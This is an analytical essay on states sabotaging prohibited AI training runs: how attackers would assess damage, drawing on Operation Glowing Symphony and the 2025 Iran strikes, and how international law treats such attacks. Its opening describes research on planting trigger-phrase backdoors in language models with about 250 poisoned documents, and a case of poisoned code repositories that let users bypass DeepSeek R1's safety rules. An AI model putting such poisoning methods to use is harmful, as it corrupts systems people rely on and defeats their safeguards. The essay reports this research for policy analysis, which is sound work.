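Corruption can also enter through a model's training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports tests of how much poisoned text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, including some text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

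Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

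The poisoned text in Anthropic's study did not ruin the models. They behaved normally unless the trigger phrase appeared, as the researchers intended, and the training runs finished on schedule. Anthropic limits the finding to simple planted behaviours with low stakes, and the largest model was far smaller than frontier systems. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour. Making a rival's model worse at everything is a different task, and the researchers did not estimate how much poisoned text that would take.

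A real example had the same narrow effect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules, but DeepSeek still got a working model.

Poisoned text would also be hard to use as a response to a breach. Developers gather most of their general training data before a run begins, so an attacker would have to plant the text before any breach occurred. If it planted the text on the public web, developers who were keeping to the agreement could collect it too. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run and often uses data from contractors. An attacker might be able to poison that data after the breach, but the developer would still have the model from the end of the main run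 and would need to repeat only the fine-tuning.

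## How would the attacker know whether the sabotage had worked?

The attacker could probably find out that a cluster had stopped, but it would struggle to learn how much training the violator had lost. The effects of covert degradation would be even harder to judge, because the model might have turned out badly anyway. Governments have disagreed about the results of both sabotage and bombing, even when inspectors could count the broken machines or satellites could photograph the craters.

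### Three questions after an attack

Battle damage assessment is the military term for estimating what an attack achieved. The American military's definition, which U.S. Cyber Command (2016) repeated in a briefing on one of its own operations, covers both lethal and non-lethal attacks. Under it, analysts estimate what the attack physically broke, what the target can no longer do, and how much that hurts the enemy's overall effort.

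For a training run, the three answers can differ widely. An attack on software may halt training for days without breaking any equipment, while one that ruins a thousand accelerators may hardly interrupt the run if the developer has spares. In either case, the attacker still would not know when the violator will finish its model, which depends on its checkpoints and other clusters. The delay to that finish date, called G earlier, determines whether there is still time for sanctions or negotiations.

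The makers of Stuxnet had unusually good information about the physical damage, because IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz and their reports became public. Even so, analysts disagree about how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program.

An outside observer of a cluster would have less evidence. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 120-day run, the cluster's power use collapses on day 40 and returns to normal on day 45. Several different events would produce this pattern.

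| What happened inside | Delay to the model | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer restarted from its latest checkpoint | About 5 days | Staff messages or a source on the training team |
| The developer distrusted three weeks of checkpoints and repeated that work | About 26 days | Staff messages or a source on the training team |
| The developer moved the run to an equally fast cluster within a day | About 1 day | Higher power use at another site |
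| The developer gave up and used the cluster for other work | Indefinite | Inspection of the cluster and its records |

If sanctions needed 15 days beyond the run's original finishing date to take effect, a five-day delay would be too short and a 26-day delay would be long enough. The attacker would have to choose its next move without knowing which delay it had caused.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

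The US military has released unusually detailed records of its attempt to answer these questions. In November 2016 Cyber Command, its cyber arm, began Operation Glowing Symphony against the online propaganda of the Islamic State. Its staff obtained administrators' passwords, deleted material such as battlefield videos and locked the group's propagandists out of their accounts, according to *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017). It was the first offensive hacking operation the Pentagon acknowledged, according to *US military declassified documents claim 'success' in hacking ISIS* (Al Arabiya, 2020).

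The planners measured both performance, meaning whether U.S. Cyber Command and its partners had carried out their tasks, and effectiveness, meaning whether the enemy's behaviour or abilities had changed. Cyber Command expected its own mission reports to supply nearly all the information on performance, but called judging effectiveness "a significantly more difficult task". In mid-November it rated the execution green, meaning successful, but presented no results on effectiveness because it was still collecting intelligence.

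In December, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* claimed that the operation had made the Islamic State lose time and resources. The command admitted that the full impact was difficult to assess and that some effects were temporary. Its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* also claimed success, but censors removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version.

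Officials at first counted the operation a success because the videos disappeared, according to a New York Times report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. About a month into the campaign, however, American intelligence officers concluded that its effect was short-lived at best, because the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers. A former defence official told Nakashima that the military counted a temporary disruption as success, while the analysts wanted proof of a lasting effect. Ash Carter, who had pressed for the campaign as defence secretary, later said he was "largely disappointed" with the command's effectiveness against the group, CyberScoop reported.

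A state enforcing an AI agreement would need to judge its sabotage by the analysts' standard. Taking a cluster offline for a day meets the military's definition of success, even if it delays the violator's model by only a day.

Public data on the Islamic State's output did not settle the argument. Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint saw a dip in propaganda releases from mid-October 2016 to January 2017, but Cyber Command's takedowns began only in November. The group was also losing many of its media staff in the fighting, and the offensive to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul had begun in mid-October. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, cites a study of English-language extremist activity on Twitter, which dropped sharply in November 2016 and did not recover. That drop coincided with the takedowns, but activity had been declining since February,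 and Twitter was closing extremist accounts throughout the period. Rita Katz, who tracks militant groups, told Nakashima that the group's main channel on the messaging app Telegram had suffered no significant disruption in six months.

Cyber Command timed its campaign to support the fighting around Mosul, so the effects of the hacking were hard to separate from those of the fighting. A government that combined sabotage with export controls would face the same difficulty. If the violator's model came late, the government might never know how much of the delay the sabotage had caused.

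### Signs from outside a cluster

A drop in power draw is the quickest outward sign that a large run has stopped. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of accelerators paused or started work together. Anyone with access to the local grid's data might notice a complete halt within minutes, but couldn't tell whether an attack or planned maintenance had caused it. A return to normal power is even weaker evidence that the run has resumed, because the developer could be using the cluster for something else. Engineers also sometimes give idle accelerators pointless calculations to keep the power supply steady.

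Almost all that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling equipment releases outdoors. Satellites with infrared sensors can record it if they pass over at the right time. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9, two American satellites whose heat measurements are public, together pass over most places once every eight days, so a six-hour outage would coincide with a pass only about 3 per cent of the time. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, though cloud can block their view as well.

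Ordinary satellite photographs are better for judging physical damage. They can show a burned roof, new cooling units or construction at a replacement site. A halt caused by corrupted software would not change how the building looks.

The timing of model releases is poor evidence of whether the sabotage worked. Companies postpone releases for commercial, legal and safety reasons, and a state that trained a prohibited model in secret might never release it. A release proves only that training finished before that date, and by then the attacker can no longer stop the run.

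### Signs from inside

Intercepted communications can reveal what the victim's staff believe has happened. A former official told Nakashima that some Islamic State militants "didn't know what the hell was going on" with their platforms. That was good evidence of confusion, but it did not show how long the disruption would last. Messages between engineers at an AI developer would be much more useful if they included the checkpoint from which the run had restarted. But the engineers might stop discussing such details on any network they suspected the attacker was reading.

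A human source on the training team could probably best tell the attacker whether the sabotage had worked, how much work the developer had thrown away, and when it now expected to finish. But a source may need days or weeks to report safely, and the victim is likely to question its staff after an attack. Insiders can also be wrong. ByteDance's engineers reportedly had trouble finding the cause when an intern interfered with their project, so a source among them might have blamed the problems on bad luck.

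The attacker could see the state of the run directly through its access, but the attack may end that access. Before Glowing Symphony, officials had what one called "a classic debate of collect vs destroy", because disrupting Islamic State's propaganda could also interrupt the quiet collection of information about the group (Volz, 2020, *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*). An attacker could try to keep a second foothold to watch the cluster afterwards, but it would have to maintain two footholds, and a thorough search by the victim might find them both.

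### Why covert degradation is the hardest to assess

Damage that looks like an ordinary failure to the victim may look like one to the attacker too. Suppose the attacker thinks there is an even chance that its sabotage took hold. It also estimates that a sabotaged run would produce a disappointing model 80 per cent of the time, and an untouched run 30 per cent of the time. If the model disappoints, the probability that the sabotage worked rises only to

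(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

These numbers are invented. Real ones would be hard to find because outsiders rarely know how well a developer expected its model to perform, or how often large runs disappoint. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can judge the finished model. If the violator keeps the model secret, the attacker's estimate may stay at 50 per cent.

The victim may also deceive the attacker. A developer that discovers hidden corruption has good reason to keep quiet, return to a clean checkpoint and keep complaining about poor results in messages it expects the attacker to read. It could even leave the corrupted run going as a decoy, though that would tie up accelerators, while false complaints would take almost no effort. The attacker would believe it had gained time while the real run continued elsewhere.

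Overt disruption avoids some of this doubt because the attacker knows what to look for and when, and can compare power use just before and just after the attack. Covert degradation has no clear before and after to compare, and its effects may spread over weeks in which the developer is also changing the run for other reasons.

### The dispute over the June 2025 strikes

Even after bombing a site, an attacker may not know how well the attack worked. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft and missiles struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, after more than a week of Israeli attacks. President Trump announced the same night that Iran's main enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Over the next ten days, officials gave very different accounts of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

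| Source | Made public | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), leaked to the press | 24 June | A few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Late June | Some enrichment could resume within months |
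| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran might have been able to run a few cascades within months but needed years to rebuild everything it had lost. Ratcliffe told members of Congress that the destruction of Iran's only plant for converting uranium to metal was a particularly serious setback, because a bomb needs uranium in that form. Analysts of a disrupted training run could also differ if one counted the days until the cluster restarted and another counted the months until the violator had a model as capable as the one it had planned.

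Intercepts did not resolve the dispute. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had overheard Iranian officials saying the strikes had done less damage than they expected. The White House replied that those officials could not know what had happened under hundreds of feet of rubble. That objection was reasonable, but it would apply equally if the officials had said everything was destroyed.

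Politics made a neutral assessment harder. The DIA described its report as preliminary and low-confidence, but it contradicted the president. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, though he did not publicly link this to the report. Analysts who expect to be punished for an unwelcome estimate may delay or soften it, and a short training run leaves little time to make up for either.

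### Strike again, escalate or accept doubt

An attacker that can't tell whether it has stopped a run might attack again. A second attack would need access that had survived the first, and possibly new approval. Approval for Glowing Symphony took eight weeks, from the written concept of 12 September 2016 to the authorisation of 8 November, partly because other agencies objected. Trump's 2018 rules require less consultation, according to Volz, so a similar decision might now be faster.

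Cyber Command first had approval for only 30 days of operations against the group's media, but it came to see them as a sustained campaign, which was still going in July 2017. A training run gives much less time for repeated attempts. If the attacker struck on day 40, caused a five-day outage and needed a month to learn that the run had resumed, about 55 days of training would be left in which to prepare another attempt.

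Escalation is the more dangerous response to doubt. An attacker that wrongly believes its sabotage failed may bomb a data centre whose run has already ended, while one that wrongly believes it worked may relax its sanctions as the violator finishes the model. The precedents suggest that the people responsible for an attack tend to overrate it. Cyber Command judged Glowing Symphony more favourably than the intelligence agencies did, and the president who ordered the strikes on Iran claimed the most complete success. A government that feared for its survival might instead wrongly assume that the sabotage had failed. Having an agency that took no part in the attack assess the results would guard against overrating the attack, but not against that fear.

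The attacker can avoid some of the doubt by planning the assessment before the attack. Cyber Command had briefed the intelligence agencies beforehand so that they were ready to watch for effects. It still concluded that it should base future measures of effectiveness on what intelligence agencies knew or were likely to find out. For a training run, planners would need to record normal power use in advance, identify other clusters that could take over the work, and decide which signs would count as success.

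An attacker can also accept the uncertainty and plan for the shortest plausible delay. In the example of the five-day outage, it would assume it had gained only a day and press ahead with sanctions or talks as if the sabotage had achieved almost nothing. This is the most cautious option, but it gives up much of the benefit of the attack.

### What inspectors could settle

Inspectors inside the data centre could answer many of these questions. They could compare the accelerators' records with the developer's account of its work, examine the checkpoints and see what the cluster was doing. They could also establish whether prohibited training had stopped, which matters more to the injured state than how much damage the sabotage did. If the violator had stopped because it feared another attack or wanted sanctions lifted, the injured state would not need to know whether the sabotage itself had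 worked.

The violator might not let inspectors in. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025, ten days after the American strikes, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the Israeli attacks began, but it could no longer verify where the material was. The attacks had ended the inspections that could have measured their effect.

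A checkpoint would be harder to trace than uranium because the developer can copy it. Inspectors who found an idle cluster and an abandoned run could not rule out a copy on another cluster. They would need to watch every site large enough to continue the training, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already require.

An agreement could require its members to keep admitting inspectors after an attack, so that refusing them would be a breach. But a refusal would not prove that training was continuing. Iran accused the IAEA of having paved the way for the strikes, and a government that had just found foreign intruders in its data centre would have a plausible security reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

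## When would international law permit it?

International law would most readily permit cyber sabotage against a state that had broken an agreement in force, and only if the attack interrupted the training run without destroying equipment. The injured state could then defend the attack as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make a violator comply. Without an agreement, a countermeasure would have no legal basis, because training a very large model breaks no generally accepted rule. Destroying equipment is hard to justify with or without an agreement, because it probably counts as a use of force.

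### If no agreement exists

In *"Attacking" Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen (2023) consider nearly the same case, cyber sabotage of China's AI development, particularly by corrupting its training data. Their summary for the Lieber Institute, *Attacking Big Data*, concludes that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force against the United States or an imminent armed attack. In most cases it isn't unlawful interference in American affairs either, so the United States would have no wrongful act to respond to.

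*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law and the precautionary principle already give states duties to deal with catastrophic AI risk. The argument is mainly useful to regulators and people bringing court cases. A state that relied on it to justify sabotage would have to show that its rival had broken one of these duties, and governments have not agreed on what the duties require.

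However, a state needs a justification only if its sabotage breaks a rule, and governments disagree about when hacking does. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to another's systems violates sovereignty. Japan says a violation requires physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial study by legal experts working with a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, takes the same view. Britain denies that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. The table applies three of these views to a training run.

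| What the attacker does | France and the African Union | Tallinn Manual and Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a hidden foothold | Unlawful | Probably lawful while it has no effect | Probably lawful |
| Secretly corrupts the training data | Unlawful | Unclear, because the harm may not show for months | Probably lawful |
| Halts the cluster | Unlawful | Unlawful if the halt is a loss of functionality | Unlawful if it is coercive intervention |

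Coercive intervention is a separate offence that nearly all governments recognise. It means forcing another state's choice on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think the attacker's intended outcome matters most. An overt outage meant to make a government abandon a project is therefore more likely to break this rule than secret data poisoning. An agreement weakens this objection to sabotage, because a government that has promised to limit its training runs is no longer free to choose their size.

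To respond quickly, an attacker needs access to the rival's systems before the rival breaches the agreement, but a countermeasure is lawful only after a breach. On the French view, that access is unlawful from the first day, even if the rival later cheats. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let parties use cyber capabilities to verify compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. That might cover monitoring a cluster, but the provision does not mention preparing to disable one.

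Kurosaki also points out that if a state considers hidden access to other countries' networks lawful, it has no clear legal complaint when it finds an intruder in its own AI systems, and so no basis for a countermeasure. He expects customary law to move towards the stricter French view as governments come to treat AI infrastructure as a strategic asset.

### Countermeasures after a breach

The rules on countermeasures come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. The UN General Assembly took note of them in *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001) and left open whether to adopt them formally.

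Article 22 excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is a valid countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions. A countermeasure can be a cyber operation, as Chatham House, a London research institute, notes. It doesn't have to resemble the original breach. The table applies the main conditions to two kinds of attack, using the International Law Commission's (2001) commentary on the Articles.

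| Condition | Outage that leaves equipment intact | Destroyed equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior breach by the target state (Article 49) | Necessary | Necessary |
| Aim of restoring compliance (Article 49) | Plausible if the violator knows how to end the outage | Doubtful, because the damage continues after the violator complies |
| Reversible effects where possible (Article 49) | Mostly satisfied, though the lost time is gone | Probably not satisfied |
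| No use of force (Article 50) | Probably satisfied, though some states disagree | Probably not satisfied |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | Strong case if only the prohibited run stops | Weaker case, because lawful work stops too |
| Call to comply, then notice and an offer to negotiate (Article 52) | Call necessary; urgency may excuse the notice | Call necessary; urgency is a weaker excuse |
| End once the violator has complied (Article 53) | Possible if the attacker can stop the outage | Stopping the attack doesn't repair the equipment |

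An injured state can decide for itself that a breach has occurred, but it bears the legal risk of being wrong. If the cluster turns out to have been serving customers rather than training a model, the sabotage was unlawful, even if the mistake was honest. Acting on weak evidence is therefore legally risky as well as politically awkward.

The Commission describes countermeasures as a way to induce compliance, not to punish. Covert degradation fits this aim badly, because a violator that blames its own engineers for the failures has no reason to start complying. A strict lawyer might also object to an overt outage, because it stops the run directly instead of persuading the government to stop it. The attacker could answer that objection better if it told the violator what to do to end the outage.

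A 1978 dispute shows how proportionality works. France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a plane of a different size in London on its flights to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response was somewhat harsher economically, but an arbitration tribunal accepted it because both measures concerned air routes and an important principle was at stake.

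Czechoslovakia lost a similar argument. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. But the court also found that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the river, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. An attack that stops only the prohibited run looks more like the airline case. Shutting down a cloud provider that hospitals and banks also use would be much harder to defend.

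A violator might rent its cluster in another country. Countermeasures excuse an otherwise unlawful act only against the state responsible for the breach, so an attack on that cluster could still violate the host's rights. The attacker would need the host's consent or separate grounds for countermeasures against it, for example that the host had signed the same agreement and failed to stop the run.

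The countermeasure must end once the violator has complied and made reparation. The attacker therefore needs a reliable way to stop the sabotage.

The duty to choose reversible countermeasures is the hardest requirement for a state that needs a long delay. It applies only when the state has several lawful and effective measures to choose from, so an attacker could argue that only destroying the accelerators would work, since a developer can recover from a short outage by restarting from its latest checkpoint. But that destruction could count as a use of force, and the ban on force has no exception for cases where milder measures fail. The attack that is easiest to justify as a countermeasure may therefore be too weak to enforce the agreement.

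### Does giving notice defeat surprise?

The injured state must give some notice before taking countermeasures, which reduces the surprise. Article 52 requires it to call on the violator to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may take "urgent countermeasures" without the announcement or the offer if they are necessary to preserve its rights, but it must still call on the violator to comply. The Commission's example is a violator that could empty its foreign bank accounts within hours of a warning.

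A violator that knew an attack was coming could search its network, cut off the attacker's access and copy its latest checkpoint to another cluster. The injured state could argue that losing this access would also mean losing its right to an effective countermeasure. That argument is reasonable for a temporary outage, which resembles the Commission's examples of freezing assets and temporary stay orders, but weaker for an attack that wrecks equipment.

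Even under the exception, the injured state must first accuse the violator and demand that it stop, but it need not reveal how it will respond. In the earlier example of a 120-day run, the state detects the breach on day 30 and its leaders decide to attack on day 40. Making the demand on day 30 would not delay the attack, but it would give the violator ten days to prepare as well as to respond. Waiting until day 39 would preserve more surprise, and the Commission accepts that the interval before a countermeasure may be short. But it also expects the accused state to have some opportunity to reply, so a demand made minutes before the attack would look like a formality.

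Going to court would not necessarily protect the violator. The injured state must suspend its countermeasures only if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. A government that filed a case but continued its training run would meet only the second condition. But Article 50 requires the injured state to follow any dispute procedure the two states have already agreed to, so a treaty with a slow compulsory procedure could delay a lawful response.

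### When a private company does the training

A government isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do. Under the Articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental authority, if the state instructs, directs or controls the conduct, or if the state adopts it as its own. Buying models from a developer or subsidising its electricity would probably not meet any of these tests. Proving that officials directed a particular training run could take longer than the run.

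A treaty can avoid this problem by making the government responsible for stopping the training. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and a separate article bans the large training runs that might lead to it. A state that let a company exceed the limit would be in breach for failing to stop the run, even if it had not ordered it.

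The call to comply is also more useful if the government didn't know about the run, because it could then send inspectors to the data centre or cut its power, which might stop the training more reliably than a foreign cyber attack. If the government refused, that would strengthen the evidence of a breach.

The company would suffer most of the damage, although the dispute is between governments. The Commission accepts that countermeasures may harm businesses indirectly, for example when a state suspends a trade agreement and firms go bankrupt. Disabling a company's machines would harm it more directly. If investors from a third country owned the company, their government might have its own claim under an investment treaty.

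### Can allies attack on the injured state's behalf?

The state with the strongest legal claim may not have the hackers to act on it. Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures in its place. It preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but doesn't specify whether these include acts that would otherwise be unlawful. In 2001 the Commission called state practice on this question limited and "embryonic".

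In 2019 Estonia became the first government to take a public position on collective countermeasures in cyberspace, saying that states not directly injured may apply countermeasures to support the victim of a malicious cyber operation. France rejected the idea a few months later, stating that "Collective counter-measures are not authorised" (quoted in Schmitt and Watts 2021). Schmitt and Watts place New Zealand between the two. According to CCDCOE, the centre in Estonia that hosted the Tallinn Manual project, New Zealand gave the idea some support, while Canada was not yet persuaded. Delerue counts 11 states that had taken a position by February 2025, each with a different position.

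An AI agreement could make this dispute less important. Article 42 treats every party as injured by a breach that radically changes the position of all the others on meeting their own obligations. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because each side gives up weapons only if the rest do. A treaty limiting AI training works the same way, so each party could probably respond in its own right. The French objection would still apply to a state outside the agreement that wanted to attack a violator at an ally's request.

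### When a cyber operation counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, but most states put the threshold higher.

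The UN Charter predates cyber operations, so lawyers judge them by their effects. Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. One factor is how directly the operation causes harm (International Law Blog, 2026). Sabotage that overheated and ruined thousands of accelerators would cause direct physical harm. A two-month delay because engineers had to repeat some training would be a less direct consequence, however much money the developer lost.

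An outage that leaves the machines working would probably not count as a use of force, but there is no agreed rule. Some states also treat a loss of functionality without physical damage as force, according to Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law*. An opinion article in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reports that a UN working group spent five years on the law of cyber operations. Negotiators removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force after some states objected.

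Stuxnet's legal status remains disputed even though it physically damaged centrifuges. The article in The National classes it as an armed attack, along with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force but that no state has called it one. Iran's silence is weak evidence that destroying equipment by hacking is permissible, because it may reflect embarrassment or caution more than a legal opinion.

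If the attack counts as force, a treaty violation is not enough to excuse it. The usual exceptions to the ban on force are the affected state's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. The ban also covers threats, so a government that publicly threatened to bomb a data centre over a treaty breach might break the law before launching anything.

If the two states are already at war, a data centre that serves both civilian and military purposes may become a lawful target, provided it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage, as UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* explains.

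### Could training a dangerous model justify self-defence?

Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state claiming self-defence would have to argue that it was preventing one. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires that the need to act leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A response that begins with ten days of deliberation does not fit that test well.

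Hendrycks and Khoja argue for a broader view of self-defence. Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for total dominance, which "can be considered an act of war". In their view, a state with sole control of superintelligence might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals could then no longer defend themselves, so waiting for an armed attack would mean giving up the right of self-defence.

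That argument is serious if its premise is true, since a rule that requires states to wait for the first attack assumes they can survive it. But the same reasoning could justify attacking almost any military programme that might one day give its owner a decisive advantage. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it said it was preventing a future bomb, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487. The article in The National defends a strict reading of the UN Charter on the grounds that it protects weaker states from stronger ones.

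The Charter also does not use "act of war" as its test. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and predict that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a predicted change in norms is not a legal justification today. Corn and Jensen's conclusion that AI development is extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack is the safer account of current law.

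An agreement would not do much to support a claim of self-defence, because a breach may occur long before the rival has a weapon. The strict limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors detect and measure a violation early, which helps to justify countermeasures. But the limit is much too low for the injured state to claim that every run above it threatens an attack. Self-defence would be more plausible if an intelligence recursion were already under way and there were evidence that its owner meant to use the result to attack.

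### Necessity

Necessity is the main defence for a state that cannot show a breach or an attack. Article 25 allows an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state can't rely on necessity if it helped to create the situation.

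The danger from AI fits some of these conditions unusually well. If an uncontrolled system could kill everyone, the peril is grave, and it would exist whether or not anyone intended an attack. But sabotage is rarely the only way to avert it while sanctions or negotiations are still possible. The rival might say that its AI programme is an essential interest too. And a state that had been racing to build the same technology would struggle to argue that it hadn't contributed to the danger.

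Imminence is the hardest condition of a necessity plea to meet. Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, saying that the dams threatened its environment and drinking water, and the ICJ rejected the plea because the peril was neither certain enough nor imminent. The court accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. That is a strong reason for a treaty, but far from certainty. Kurosaki calls the necessity defence narrow and contested, and doubts that it could cover even hidden tampering with a state's own AI systems.

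Necessity can't excuse a violation of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside even by treaty. Most lawyers count the ban on aggressive force as one, so a state that destroys a data centre has little chance of excusing the attack on grounds of necessity.

### What a treaty could add

The simplest way for negotiators to change the legal position before anyone cheats is to let the injured state stop complying. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party to a two-sided treaty suspend or end it if the other party commits a serious enough breach, called a material breach. The injured state could then lawfully restart its own training. Suspending the treaty would not authorise sabotage, because the general rules on sovereignty and force would still apply.

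Suspension may also be slow. The convention normally gives the other party at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. In the example above, the period for a notice sent on day 30 would end on day 120, as the training finished. An AI agreement could set a shorter period, and probably should.

Referral to the Security Council could provide the strongest authority, since the Council can approve sanctions or force. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows its governing body to refer serious violations to the Council, and Scher and colleagues envisage something similar. But the United States and China can each veto Council action, so referral would fail in a dispute between them, the two countries most likely to train a frontier model. It might work against a smaller state that built a secret cluster.

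The third option is consent. If a state agrees in advance that other parties may interrupt a prohibited run, an interruption within those terms does not violate its rights. The treaty could also settle who decides, what evidence is enough and how much warning is required. It could also restrict how states respond to a breach. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need authorisation before they suspend trade concessions over another member's failure to comply with a ruling. A similar rule in an AI treaty would protect states against false accusations, but the authorisation could easily arrive after the model was finished.

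### Protective actions in the draft agreement

Parties to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would consent to more than an outage. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions may include cyber sabotage, seizure of clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party may take them only as a last resort after other pressure, which may include an appeal to the Security Council.

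The draft defines the trigger very broadly. Unauthorised AI development that exceeds the draft's training limits automatically counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so the attacker would not have to prove what the developer intended. This would save time in a dispute over evidence, but it would also expose a commercial project slightly above the limit to the same response as a deliberate bid for dominance.

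The draft also requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker to minimise harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not seize territory permanently or use the action to change the government. It must publish a statement, immediately or as soon as security permits, identifying the targets and the conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements.

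This improves on the general law for cyber sabotage because parties would have accepted in advance that a prohibited run might be interrupted, and because the statement would tell the violator how to end the attack. The treaty would let the attacker wait a short time before admitting responsibility, but it would not allow permanent secrecy, so a state that tried to pass its sabotage off as ordinary faults would breach it.

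The draft also has a process that could run before an attack. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the governing Executive Council orders an inspection, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. On paper, these steps could all be finished during the ten days the injured state's leaders spent deliberating.

But the Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If the United States accused China of a breach, China could block both an inspection and a finding that it had broken the treaty. If the United States then attacked a Chinese cluster, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. So in the most important case, each government would judge its own evidence. The draft's credible-evidence test might also protect an attacker that turned out to be wrong,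 whereas the 2001 Articles would make the attacker responsible for the mistake.

The legal basis for military attacks is much weaker. Article XII says that self-defence under the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, but the parties can't widen the Charter's exceptions by agreement, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. It is also doubtful that a state can validly consent years in advance to being bombed, especially if its government objects at the time of the attack.

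The draft also claims a right to act against states that never joined, and against any party that withdraws after the required 12 months' notice. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that didn't accept it, so an attack on a non-member's cluster would have to be justified under general international law. If the non-member had made no promise about AI training, even a brief outage couldn't be justified as a response to a breach.

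## Would sabotage stop a prohibited run, delay it or only slow it?

Sabotage would most likely delay a prohibited run by days or weeks, and only if the attacker already had access to the cluster. A delay of a month or more would usually take physical damage that the violator couldn't quickly repair, or the violator no longer trusting its saved work. Stopping the run for good would depend mainly on the violator's government deciding to give up.

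### What counts as stopping, delaying or slowing

A day after an attack, a cluster can look much the same from outside whether the run has been stopped, delayed or only slowed. These outcomes differ in when, if ever, the violator reaches the prohibited result.

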